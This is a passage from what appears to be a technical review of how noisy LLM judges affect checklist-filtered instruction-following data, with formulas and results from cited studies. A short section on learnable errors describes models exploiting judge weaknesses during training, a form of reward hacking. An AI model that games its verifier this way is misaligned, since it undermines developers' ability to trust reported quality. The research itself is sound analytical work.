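$$\text{purity} = \left[\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}\right]^k.$$

The next table applies this to 10,000 candidates with five constraints each. The judge accepts 95% of met constraints ($t = 0.95$) and 10% of violated ones ($f = 0.1$).

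| Chance of meeting each constraint ($p$) | Candidates that meet all five | Accepted | Accepted and correct | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7,738 | 6,155 | 5,987 | 97% |
| 0.8 | 3,277 | 2,887 | 2,536 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 313 | 399 | 242 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 24 | 56 | 19 | 33% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but purity falls as prompts get harder because the responses contain more violations for it to miss. At $p = 0.5$, the filter accepts more responses than there are correct ones.

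A correct response passes the filter only if the judge answers all five questions correctly, which happens with probability $t^k$, or 77% here. The judge therefore discards 23% of correct responses, whether the prompt is easy or hard. At $p = 0.5$, eliminating these false negatives would raise purity only from 61% to 62%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 77%.

Each extra question makes the filter reject some correct responses, which is one reason Tkachenko and colleagues recommend using as few criteria as necessary. But leaving out a real constraint lowers purity more than checking it does. An unchecked constraint contributes a factor of $p$ to the formula, or 0.8 in the second row, while a checked one contributes 0.97.

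Neither part of the independence assumption is realistic. Violations cluster, because a response that drifts off topic tends to violate several constraints at once, and it passes the filter only if the judge overlooks all of them. If every response met either all five constraints or none, purity at $p = 0.5$ would be above 99.9%. The judge's errors can cluster too, for example when a response that looks good at first gets lenient verdicts on every constraint. If the judge overlooked every violation in a tenth of the responses and none in the rest, purity would be only 22%. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what raises or lowers purity than for predicting it in a real dataset.

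### Measured error rates

The most direct measurements of $t$ and $f$ come from *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges for a benchmark of long conversations. *SEQUOR* paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had a model write two answers for each pair, one that followed the constraint and one that deliberately broke it. Four candidate judges rejected 9 to 15% of the compliant answers and accepted 1 to 2% of the violating ones.

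The measured false positive rates are probably lower than they would be in ordinary filtering. The test used deliberate violations, which are easier to spot than near misses, and Canaverde and colleagues had already removed constraints on which three of the four judges often disagreed. The measured false negative rates may be too high, because the researchers checked only some of the answers by hand and a few labeled "compliant" may have broken the constraint.

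Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, found far more false positives. They tested verifiers on 820 pieces of writing, each with an instruction that contained 2 to 10 constraints. In 391 cases the text met the whole instruction, and in 429 it didn't. The same model, GPT-4.1, did the checking in five ways:

| Method | Violating texts accepted | Compliant texts rejected | Purity of the accepted texts |
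|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict, simple prompt | 81% | 0.5% | 53% |
| One overall verdict, optimised prompt | 10% | 44% | 84% |
| Debate between three roles | 27% | 15% | 74% |
| A verdict on each constraint | 19% | 13% | 81% |
| The same, with code where possible | 5% | 5% | 94% |

Filtering with the simple prompt raised the share of compliant texts only from 48% to 53%. The fourth method is closest to a checklist filter, although the model also had to work out the constraints itself. Adding code removed most of the remaining errors. With the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, however, the method with code did worse than the simple prompt, largely because the model tried to use code to check constraints such as topic.

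*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) covers longer outputs. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, contains 2,458 human-labelled yes/no judgements about research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens, and records of coding agents at work, which average about 49,000. Peng and colleagues scored 18 judges by balanced accuracy, the average of $t$ and $1 - f$, on which random guessing scores 50%. The best scores were 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding records, close to the human reference scores of 94.5% and 90.5%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 51.6% and 61.7%.

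Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can perform differently as filters. A judge with $t = 0.99$ and $f = 0.19$ scores 90%, and so does one with $t = 0.81$ and $f = 0.01$. With five constraints and $p = 0.5$, the first, more lenient judge keeps 95% of the correct responses, but only 42% of the responses it accepts are correct. The second, stricter judge keeps only 35% of the correct responses, but 94% of those it accepts are correct.

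Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, compared the judge, GPT-4o-mini, with two human experts on 250 responses. The eight constraints concerned meaning and business or legal requirements, such as supporting every claim with evidence. The judge's agreement scores with the experts were 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts' score with each other was 0.94. The paper doesn't report which way the judge erred. But in the main experiment, the judge rated six of the eight constraints as followed more than 92% of the time by every model, which suggests it was lenient.

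Rates for weaker judges appear in Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, nearly all about reinforcement learning. In one of those studies, a weak judge had false positive and false negative rates of 10.3% and 6.8% on medical rubrics, and 19.8% and 4.4% on science rubrics. The reference was a panel of stronger models, not people. The next table puts those rates and two of Canaverde and colleagues' judges into the purity formula, again with five constraints:

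| Judge | $t$ | $f$ | Purity at $p = 0.8$ | Purity at $p = 0.5$ | Correct responses kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, deliberate violations | 0.911 | 0.013 | 98% | 93% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B, deliberate violations | 0.849 | 0.017 | 98% | 91% | 44% |
| Weak judge, medical rubrics | 0.932 | 0.103 | 87% | 59% | 70% |
| Weak judge, science rubrics | 0.956 | 0.198 | 78% | 39% | 80% |

### Which constraints judges get wrong

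Peng and colleagues examined the strongest judges' errors and found two main types. Sometimes a judge treats partial evidence as full satisfaction, which produces a false positive. For example, a travel answer that covers beaches and food but not culture still gets a yes. At other times a judge adds a requirement of its own, which produces a false negative. It might reject a party invitation that asks guests to "bring something to share" because it doesn't contain the word "dish".

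Su and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1 tends to estimate the number of words in a text instead of counting them, so a text with the right topic and tone but the wrong length could pass. This supports checking counting constraints with programs, but programs don't remove every error. When Su and colleagues used code, 23 false positives remained. In all of them, GPT-4.1 had altered the text while passing it to the program, and the altered version met the instruction.

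Judges differ in their other weaknesses. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,486 verification questions about real model responses and compared four judges' accuracy on each type of constraint. GPT-4o was right on 79% of questions about style and tone but only 61% of those about the order of items. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was right on 95% of the ordering questions, and its lowest score was 82%, on questions about whether a response stayed in an assigned role. Most of the judges also scored below average on topic scope, format and general quality.

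These accuracies understate how well judges do on ordinary checklists. To build the benchmark, Pan and colleagues had four models answer whole checklists and discarded every question on which all four agreed. Unanimous answers were right 96.6% of the time on a human-labelled sample, so the benchmark leaves out most of the easy questions. The benchmark's labels also come mainly from models, and they matched human judgement in 85% of the cases the researchers checked.

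### Separate questions, repeated votes and larger judges

In RubricEval, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 82% when it answered each question in a separate call and 70% when it answered the whole checklist at once. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 77% and 70%. Both models wrote out their reasoning first, which added 7 to 9 points in every condition.

The benchmark's design probably exaggerates the advantage of separate calls. It uses questions on which models disagreed when they answered whole checklists, which selects for cases where that format causes trouble, and many of its labels come from models that answered one question at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch, by contrast, found that their main conclusions about judges held in both formats. Response length may explain some of the difference. Peng and colleagues saw small, mixed effects from combining questions about research reports,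 but on the much longer coding records, every judge they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five questions, often by more than ten points.

The wording of the judge's prompt also affects its accuracy. Peng and colleagues tried a strict prompt that counted a constraint as met only if the response satisfied it explicitly and completely. On coding records, this prompt raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points but lowered that of Kimi K2.6, a stronger judge, by 9.2 points. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt tuned for one judge will suit another.

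Repeated votes help only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a judge's false positive rate is 10%. A majority vote over five attempts cuts the rate to 0.9% if the judge has a one-in-ten chance of accepting any given violation on each attempt, but it changes nothing if the judge always accepts the same tenth of violations. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement came within three to five votes, and the errors that remained after that were mostly ones the judge repeated.

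Larger judges are usually better, up to a point. Li and colleagues compared models' verdicts with human ones on 940 criteria from RubricHub, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.58 and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 0.74, but the 120- and 235-billion-parameter models still scored between 0.74 and 0.80.

How recent a model is can matter as much as its size. On the easier part of RubricEval, Qwen3-8B scored 82%, about the same as Llama-3.3-70B, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 64%. Filters built with older small models may therefore have been much noisier than filters built with today's models of the same size.

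Small models' internal activations may also contain information that their written verdicts don't reflect. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On science rubrics, the classifier scored 0.835 on a measure of agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts, compared with 0.443 for the same model's written verdicts and 0.609 for those of an 8-billion-parameter model. However, the classifier was trained on GPT-4o's labels, so it would also learn to repeat GPT-4o's mistakes.

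### When judges make the same mistakes

Developers might hope to remove more errors by asking several different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. Their task was to decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it, and 100 people had labelled each item. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of $m$ judges is worth about

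$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. On the main dataset the correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have all been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges.

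People also disagree on many of those items, so judges may share fewer errors on clear-cut constraints. Peng and colleagues found an average overlap of 16 to 21% between the errors of three leading judges. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, this is higher than the roughly 5% expected from two independent judges who each err 10% of the time.

Requiring two judges to agree helps less when their errors are correlated. Two independent judges with $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.1$ would both accept a violation 1% of the time, and at $p = 0.5$ requiring agreement would raise purity from 61% to 95%. With a correlation of 0.391, they would both accept a violation 4.5% of the time, and purity would rise only to 79%.

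Filtering is likely to work even less well when a model judges its own responses, as in UltraIF's self-alignment setting. If a model treats a few uses of "thou" as enough for Shakespeare's tone, it will write that way and then approve the result. Suppose one violation in five comes from such a misunderstanding, and the judge always approves it. The overall false positive rate then rises from 10% to 28%, and purity at $p = 0.5$ falls from 61% to 27%. The one-in-five share is only an assumption. An and colleagues' self-trained model did improve, so its verdicts must have been somewhat informative.

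Even a separate judge's error rate depends on which model wrote the responses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge without reference answers caught 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. A developer who measures a judge's errors on weak responses and then uses it to filter a stronger model's output could badly overestimate how much of the filtered data is correct.

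### Random errors and errors a model can learn

A model can learn the right behaviour from a noisy judge if the errors are random. When a model trains on its own accepted responses, the first steps make acceptance more likely. For one constraint, the probability of acceptance is

$$a = f + (t - f)\,p.$$

If $t$ and $f$ are constant and $t$ is greater than $f$, the only way to raise $a$ is to raise $p$. The update therefore has the right direction, but it is weaker than with a perfect judge. With $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.1$, it is 19% weaker at $p = 0.5$ and 54% weaker at $p = 0.1$, so the judge's errors weaken the update most on hard prompts, where $p$ is low.

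If some feature of a response makes the judge more likely to overlook a violation, however, training can raise $a$ by making that feature more common, without improving $p$. Superficial patterns can sway judges, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of verifier errors matters more than their rate. In one experiment they cite, flipping the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions lowered a Qwen model's final accuracy only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In another, on arithmetic, a false positive that the model could learn to trigger reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Random errors can also do serious damage, since a Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped.

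Nearly all of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a model can discover the judge's weaknesses over many steps. Filtering is usually less vulnerable to this problem because developers score the candidates once, before training, so it can reinforce only patterns already present in those candidates. Repeated rounds of sampling and filtering would give the model more opportunity to learn the judge's weaknesses.

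### What a wrong verdict does in SFT and DPO

In SFT, the model imitates a wrongly accepted response, including its violation. At $p = 0.5$ in the worked example, 39% of the training examples would be flawed, but about four-fifths of those would miss only one constraint out of five. Kim and colleagues saw no visible harm from fine-tuning on responses that met four out of five constraints. The flawed examples are still far better than unfiltered ones, which would miss half their constraints on average.

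False negatives do more damage in DPO because a rejected response becomes an example of what to avoid. A pair is empty, as far as the constraints are concerned, if both responses meet the same number of them, and reversed if the rejected response meets more. The following table uses the same judge and pairs a random accepted response with a random rejected one:

| $p$ | Correctly ordered pairs | Empty pairs | Reversed pairs |
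|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 53% | 46% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 15% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 8% | 2% |

For preference pairs, unlike SFT, the judge's mistakes do more harm on easy prompts than on hard ones. Most responses to easy prompts are correct, so nearly half of those the judge rejects are actually correct. On hard prompts, rejected responses usually miss two or three constraints, so the accepted response is still better even if it misses one. Filtered pairs from hard prompts may therefore be more reliable than filtered SFT examples from the same prompts.

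An empty pair still trains the model on whatever else distinguishes the two responses, which may include the feature that misled the judge. Reversed pairs are rare here, but DPO gives them extra weight as training goes on. Once the model has learned a constraint, a correctly ordered pair might have a margin of 2 and a weight of 0.12. A reversed pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much.

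### Does a better judge train a better model?

Li and colleagues tested four judges in RubricHub's reinforcement learning stage, where the rubric scores served directly as rewards. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each judge and measured the results on two medical benchmarks:

| Judge | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 60.3 | 71.8 |
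| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 62.3 | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | 66.2 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 66.4 | 77.7 |

Replacing the weakest judge with the strongest raised the HealthBench score from 60.3 to 66.4, but the weakest judge alone produced 37.5 of the 43.6 points gained with the strongest. Scores only loosely tracked the judges' agreement with people. Moving from the 7-billion to the 30-billion-parameter judge greatly improved agreement but added only 2 points on HealthBench and nothing on LLMEval-Med. The larger judges agreed with people only slightly more than the 30-billion-parameter judge, yet they added about 4 points on HealthBench and 6 to 8 on LLMEval-Med.

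Xie and colleagues also used their judges to provide rewards for training. Training with the 1.7-billion-parameter classifier raised a model's score on science rubrics from 0.232 to 0.643, while training with the 8-billion-parameter model's written verdicts raised it to 0.594. The 8-billion-parameter judge was less accurate and took over ten times as long to run, but it still produced almost nine-tenths of the classifier's gain.

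Gupta and Joshi report a sharper divide in a study of judges that compare answers with a reference. Judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the trained model worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. They also cite a verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Accuracy seems to matter much more when a judge is poor than when it is fairly good, though the point where this changes probably varies with the task.

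These experiments all used reinforcement learning, so they give only indirect evidence about filters. UltraIF gives more direct evidence, because An and colleagues ran SFT on 10,000 examples with either an 8-billion or a 70-billion-parameter Llama supervisor. With the smaller supervisor, scores were about 4 points lower on InFoBench and FollowBench but almost 2 points higher on IFEval. But the supervisor did more than judge the responses, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from its verdicts.

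## Which prompts does the filter remove?

When every candidate response to a prompt fails, the all-pass rule leaves nothing to fine-tune on, and the prompt drops out. To see which prompts this affects, assume that the judge makes no mistakes. An instruction has $k$ constraints, and the generating model meets each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. A response then passes with probability

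$$q = p^k.$$

All $K$ candidates fail with probability $(1-q)^K$, so the prompt supplies at least one fine-tuning example with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^K.$$

A preference pair needs both a pass and a fail. All $K$ candidates pass with probability $q^K$, so the prompt supplies a pair with probability

$$1 - q^K - (1-q)^K.$$

With four candidates and five constraints, the formulas give these prompt yields:

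| Chance of meeting each constraint ($p$) | Responses that pass | Prompts with an example | Prompts with a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 100% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 100% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 97% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 80% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 28% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 1% | 4% | 4% |

In a set of 100 easier prompts with $p = 0.9$ and 100 hard prompts with $p = 0.6$, about 97 of the easier prompts and 28 of the hard ones survive, so the hard prompts' share falls from half to about 22%. If the developer keeps every passing response rather than one per prompt, the hard prompts supply only 12% of the examples. RubricHub's score threshold can drop prompts in the same way, although a response can clear it without meeting every criterion.

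Sampling more candidates keeps more prompts, but it helps less when prompts have many constraints. At $p = 0.6$, sampling 16 candidates raises the yield from 28% to 73%. If those prompts have ten constraints, however, only 0.6% of responses pass, and 64 candidates per prompt keep only about a third of the prompts. Keeping 90% would take about 380 candidates per prompt.

### Preference pairs lose the easiest prompts too

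At $p = 0.99$, nearly every prompt yields a fine-tuning example, but only 18% yield a preference pair, because all four candidates pass on the others. With four candidates, the share of prompts that yield a pair peaks at 87.5%, when half of the responses pass. Preference data therefore comes mostly from prompts of medium difficulty for the model that wrote the responses.

Some developers deliberately remove both the easiest and the hardest prompts. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a prompt only if the sampled responses include at least two successes and two failures. With four samples, this would keep 35% of the prompts with $p = 0.9$ in the example above and 3% of those with $p = 0.6$.

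### How success falls as constraints are added

The formulas assume that $p$ stays fixed as $k$ grows, which measurements suggest is too optimistic. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) combined the same 216 writing tasks with 1 to 10 compatible constraints that code could check, varying only the number and choice of constraints. In one set of results, 57.4% of responses met all of five constraints and 21.3% met all of ten. If $p$ were constant, the rate for ten constraints would be the square of the rate for five, or 33%.

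The fall can be much steeper. In *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked models to write a sentence containing a list of keywords. GPT-3.5's success rate dropped from 98% with three keywords to 13% with fifteen. A constant $p$ would have given 90% with fifteen. Fifteen randomly chosen words are hard to fit into one sentence, so each keyword probably made the others harder to include.

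Models can follow more rules at once when the rules are very simple. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, had GPT-4o mini replace particular words in a meaningless text and estimated that it could handle about 37 such rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. The all-pass rule would still reject most of these responses, since only 15% would get all 37 replacements right if each rule applied once and errors were independent.

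The most detailed measurements come from Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. This August 2026 study tested 15 models on 36 types of constraint, in combinations of 1 to 12, and checked every constraint with code. Averaged over the models, the share of individual constraints met was close to

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1},$$

so each added constraint multiplied the rate by about 0.92. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, met 98.4% of constraints when there was only one, 90.4% when there were five and 53.0% when there were twelve. For 12 of the 15 models, the chance of meeting every constraint was below half by the time there were three.

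This decline greatly reduces prompt yield. Suppose an instruction has twelve constraints and the developer samples four candidates. If GPT-5.5 kept its five-constraint rate of 90.4%, the formula would give a yield of 76%. At its actual rate of 53.0%, the formula gives about 0.2%.

Vasileva calibrated the constraints to be neither trivial nor nearly impossible, and some, such as solving a logic puzzle, are rare in ordinary requests, so the exact rates won't carry over to a typical training set. But the smallest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and the 7- or 8-billion-parameter models that generate their own training data in some pipelines would probably do worse on the same prompts.

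Real instructions for AI agents can be even harder to satisfy completely. *AGENTIF* (2025) reports that the tested models almost never followed the whole instruction when it exceeded 6,000 words. An all-pass filter would remove almost all of those prompts.

### Do constraints fail independently?

Without independence, $p$ says much less about how often a whole response passes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the limits for any process in which every step has to succeed. Applied to $k$ constraints that a model meets equally often, they are

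$$1 - k(1-p) \;\le\; q \;\le\; p,$$

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative. At $p = 0.9$ and $k = 5$, $q$ must lie between 50% and 90%, so the yield from four candidates is at least 94% whatever the correlations. At $p = 0.6$, $q$ can be anything from 0 to 60%, and the yield anything from 0 to 97%. The loss of hard prompts therefore depends heavily on whether the failures fall on the same responses.

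Vasileva measured whether constraints fail independently with a correlation coefficient, $\varphi$, which is zero for two independent constraints and one if they always fail together. The average over 601 pairs of constraints was 0.067, and 54% of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. This supports the independence assumption for most pairs.

Using an average $p$ in $p^k$ can greatly underestimate how often responses meet every constraint. At eight constraints, the models met about 41% of individual constraints and met all eight in 5.7% of responses, but 0.41 to the eighth power is only 0.08%. Mixing strong and weak models explains part of the gap, since applying the formula to each model separately and averaging gives about 1.5%. Differences between easy and hard combinations of constraints probably explain much of the rest. Some failures also affected a whole response at once, for example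 when a model didn't mark its answer properly and the programs checked its reasoning text instead.

A developer who estimates $q$ from an average $p$ will therefore expect too few responses to pass overall. The responses that pass will also be concentrated on fewer prompts than the estimate implies.

### Repeated attempts at the same prompt

Prompt yield also depends on how likely a second candidate is to pass where the first failed. Vasileva gave three models five attempts per prompt. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every prompt at a given number of constraints, the share of prompts with at least one passing response would have risen by at most 51 to 54 percentage points. It rose by 22 to 24. The five responses were nearly always worded differently, but they tended to fail on the same prompts.

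The formula can produce this pattern if prompts differ in difficulty. A model that passes 30% of the time on every prompt will succeed at least once in five attempts on 83% of them. A model that passes 60% of the time on half of the prompts and never on the other half also has an average pass rate of 30%, but it will succeed at least once in five attempts on just under half of all prompts. In the second case, a developer who puts the average pass rate into the yield formula will overestimate how many prompts survive, and the filter will remove the hardest ones.

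Data from other tasks show a similar split. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trains coding agents, reports that for most software issues, its model either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. In *LongZero* (2026), models answered questions they had generated about long documents. Qwen3-8B gave both right and wrong answers to only 13.1% of its questions, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to 17.7%. Neither project used constraint checklists, but a preference filter would have kept few prompts in either case.

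More randomness in sampling may not help much. In the keyword experiment by Li and colleagues, changing temperature and similar settings moved the average share of keywords included by no more than about 4 points. But prompt yield depends on whether the model missed different keywords on each attempt, which that average doesn't show.

Some prompts are impossible to satisfy. The *LongZero* researchers noticed that questions their models always failed were often defective, for example because two documents gave conflicting values for the same fact. Combining constraints at random also creates many impossible prompts. Vasileva had to reject about 32% of random combinations of four constraints as incompatible, 82% of those with eight and 98% of those with twelve. A filter with a perfect judge removes every impossible prompt, so a low prompt yield can result from badly made prompts as well as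 difficult ones.

### Which constraints become rarer

Constraints that require a model to keep track of something throughout the response fail most often as more are added. In Vasileva's experiment, structural constraints, such as exact numbers of words or paragraphs, lost ground about twice as fast as lexical ones, such as including or avoiding given words. The averages over all combinations differed widely:

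| Constraint | Share of responses that met it |
|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 90% |
| Use no digits | 83% |
| Include given words | 80% |
| Use no word twice | 28% |
| Write an exact number of words or characters | 15% or less |

Many of the failing responses came close to passing. On the constraint against repeating a word, responses averaged 79% with partial credit, although only 28% passed.

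Where a requirement applies in the response can also matter. Kutomanov describes an experiment in which models had to meet format requirements while working on a harder task. Compliance fell most, by up to 50%, for requirements that applied at the end of the answer, and hardly fell for prohibitions.

For example, suppose that every prompt has five constraints, four of them with $p = 0.9$. In half of the prompts, the fifth is to avoid a given word, also with $p = 0.9$. In the other half, it is an exact word count, with $p = 0.3$. Filtering with four candidates then gives the model less practice at word counts, the constraint it handles worst. The word-count prompts fall from half of the prompts to 38% of those that survive, and they supply only 25% of the examples if the developer keeps every passing response.

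Combinations matter less than one might expect, at least among compatible constraints. The most strongly related pairs in Vasileva's data depended on the same feature of the response. For example, an exact sentence count and an acrostic (a word spelled by the first letters of the sentences) had a $\varphi$ of about 0.5, because a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both. Such a pair is easier to satisfy than two independent constraints with the same individual pass rates. If a model meets each constraint half the time, it meets both in 37.5% of responses when $\varphi$ is 0.5, compared with 25% when the constraints are independent.

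Other combinations of constraints conflict but can still be met. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gives the example of limiting a response's total words, its number of sentences and the length of each sentence. Any two of these limits are easier to follow than all three. Measured conflict between pairs of instructions rose as the number of instructions increased from two to ten, which the paper says partly explains the decline in success. In Vasileva's data, by contrast, only one pair of constraints was noticeably harder to meet together than separately. The difference may come from the choice of constraints, and a training set built from real requests could resemble either.

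### How to read UltraIF's high pass rate

An and colleagues report how much of the generated data passed for UltraIF and AutoIF:

| | SFT data | DPO data |
|---|---|---|
| UltraIF | 85% | 60% |
| AutoIF | 20% | 26% |

The UltraIF paper concludes that its method reduces the cost of producing the same amount of data by a factor of three to five. The table supports a factor of 4.3 for SFT but only 2.3 for DPO.

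The two methods' pass rates may not measure the same thing. An and colleagues don't define the pass rate precisely. Dong and colleagues also report a rate of 26% for AutoIF when Llama-3-70B supervised it, but they define it as the share of samples that scored well on how the constraint, the user's query and the response fit together. AutoIF attaches constraints to randomly chosen queries, which can produce a request for a news article of no more than two words. UltraComposer learned to write constraints that suit the instruction, so UltraIF should have fewer such prompts to discard. To the extent that this explains the difference, the cost saving is real and the discarded prompts had little value.

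UltraIF's lower rate for DPO is roughly what the pair formula predicts. If each response passed with probability 0.85, four candidates would supply a pair for 48% of prompts and six would for 62%, because for many prompts every response would pass. But the DPO rounds also used harder instructions, which could lower the rate on their own.

A rate of 85% could also mean that the constraints were easy. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote the responses in one of UltraIF's two main settings. In Vasileva's study, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model met only 56% of constraints even with one per prompt. UltraIF's examples look much less demanding, such as explaining the meaning of life in five paragraphs or writing a homepage in WordPress.

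Verified data can be mostly easy even when each prompt has several constraints. *VISA* (2026) describes a pipeline for instructions that involve images, with an average of 4.87 constraints per sample. Its verifier flagged 5.6% of the constraints as failures, and the pipeline labelled 82.6% of the samples easy and 1.5% hard. The paper attributes these results to the strength of the model it probed.

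Leniency in the judge is another possible explanation. Harada and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with exact checks by code:

| Constraints per prompt | Responses that met all of them, according to code | According to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

At ten constraints, at least two-thirds of the responses GPT-4o accepted must have violated at least one. GPT-4o's judgments also missed most of the decline from five constraints to ten, so a filter that relies on them would seem to remove far fewer hard prompts than it should. Many of these constraints involve counting or exact formatting, which language models judge poorly, so the gap may be smaller for constraints on tone or topic. UltraIF's questions cover both kinds of constraint.

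A test by Canaverde and colleagues suggests how to separate easy constraints from a lenient judge. To find trivial constraints for their benchmark, they sampled responses to 100 tasks without stating the constraint and had judges decide whether the responses met it anyway. They kept a constraint only if every judge found that at least 70% of the responses did not. With human labels added, the same test would distinguish three explanations for a high pass rate:

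| Explanation | Responses the filter accepted | Responses written without the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is lenient | People find many violations | The judge accepts many that people reject |
| The constraint is trivial | People find few violations | People and the judge accept most |
| The model follows the constraint easily | People find few violations | People and the judge reject most |

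It would also help to swap the filters, running AutoIF's kind of verifier program on UltraIF's countable constraints and UltraIF's judge on AutoIF's prompts. This would show how much of the gap in pass rates comes from the checking and how much from the prompts. An and colleagues report neither comparison.

### The missing count of constraints before and after

No published study of a checklist filter appears to report the mix of constraint types both before and after filtering. RECAST (Guo et al.) reports that 355,751 constraints remained after GPT-4o removed those the responses had not met, but it does not break them down by type before or after that step. Its filter also worked differently, deleting the unmet constraints and keeping the responses.

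Work on other kinds of filters comes closer to answering this question. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports how many prompts were dropped because no response passed in five tries, and the average number of tries needed. These figures give the prompt yield but don't show which kinds of prompts were lost.

*STaD* (2026) compares benchmark questions before and after a filter that it applied for a different purpose. On Math-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered 36.63% of the original questions and 46.44% of those the filter kept. By the paper's counts, the filter kept 74% of the questions the model answered correctly and 49% of those it got wrong, yet the proportions of different topics stayed similar. The paper suggests that the removed questions were mostly ambiguous or noisy.

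## Does losing hard prompts harm the trained model?

Losing hard prompts probably harms the trained model in mathematics, where models fine-tuned on data that kept more of the hard problems scored higher. Most experiments with DPO suggest otherwise, including one that compared training prompts with four, five and six constraints. No published study appears to have tested this with a checklist filter.

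### Hard problems in mathematics datasets

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined part of MetaMathQA, a popular training set partly generated by GPT-3.5. For this part, MetaMathQA's creators sampled new solutions to the training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, and kept those with the correct final answer. No new solution survived for 51.1% of the problems at the hardest level. That level had the most problems in the original collection but supplied only 10.5% of the new solutions.

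More sampling would probably have solved most of those problems. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model, solved about 90% of a set of MATH test problems at least once in a little over 100 attempts at each.

Ordinary rejection sampling favours easier problems, so Tong and colleagues tried two other allocation rules. Uniform keeps sampling until each problem has 40 correct responses. Prop2Diff sets each problem's target in proportion to the share of its responses that are wrong, from at least one correct response for the easiest problems up to 192 for the hardest. Both rules cap the number of attempts.

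The next table shows how many correct responses three problems would get under each rule, with the average number of attempts needed in brackets.

| Chance that a response is correct | Ordinary, 60 attempts each | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54 | 40 (44) | 19 (21) |
| 50% | 30 | 40 (80) | 96 (192) |
| 5% | 3 | 40 (800) | 182 (3,640) |

The sampling took about 150 million responses and 160 days of computing time on a single A100 graphics processor. Tong and colleagues then fine-tuned four models on about 590,000 examples from each rule. The problems and the generator were the same throughout. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

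| Model | Ordinary | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The two weaker models gained 3.1 to 4.5 points and the two stronger ones gained about 1. The gains came mainly from harder tests. Prop2Diff raised the MATH scores of Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B by almost 7 points, but it lowered all four models' scores on GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

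This comparison is good evidence about the mix of problems, because the training sets were the same size. It is weaker evidence about losing every solution to a problem, because the ordinary set probably left far fewer problems with no solutions than MetaMathQA did. Forty solutions per problem made about 591,000 examples, so there were roughly 15,000 problems, and the ordinary set must also have averaged about 40 solutions for each.

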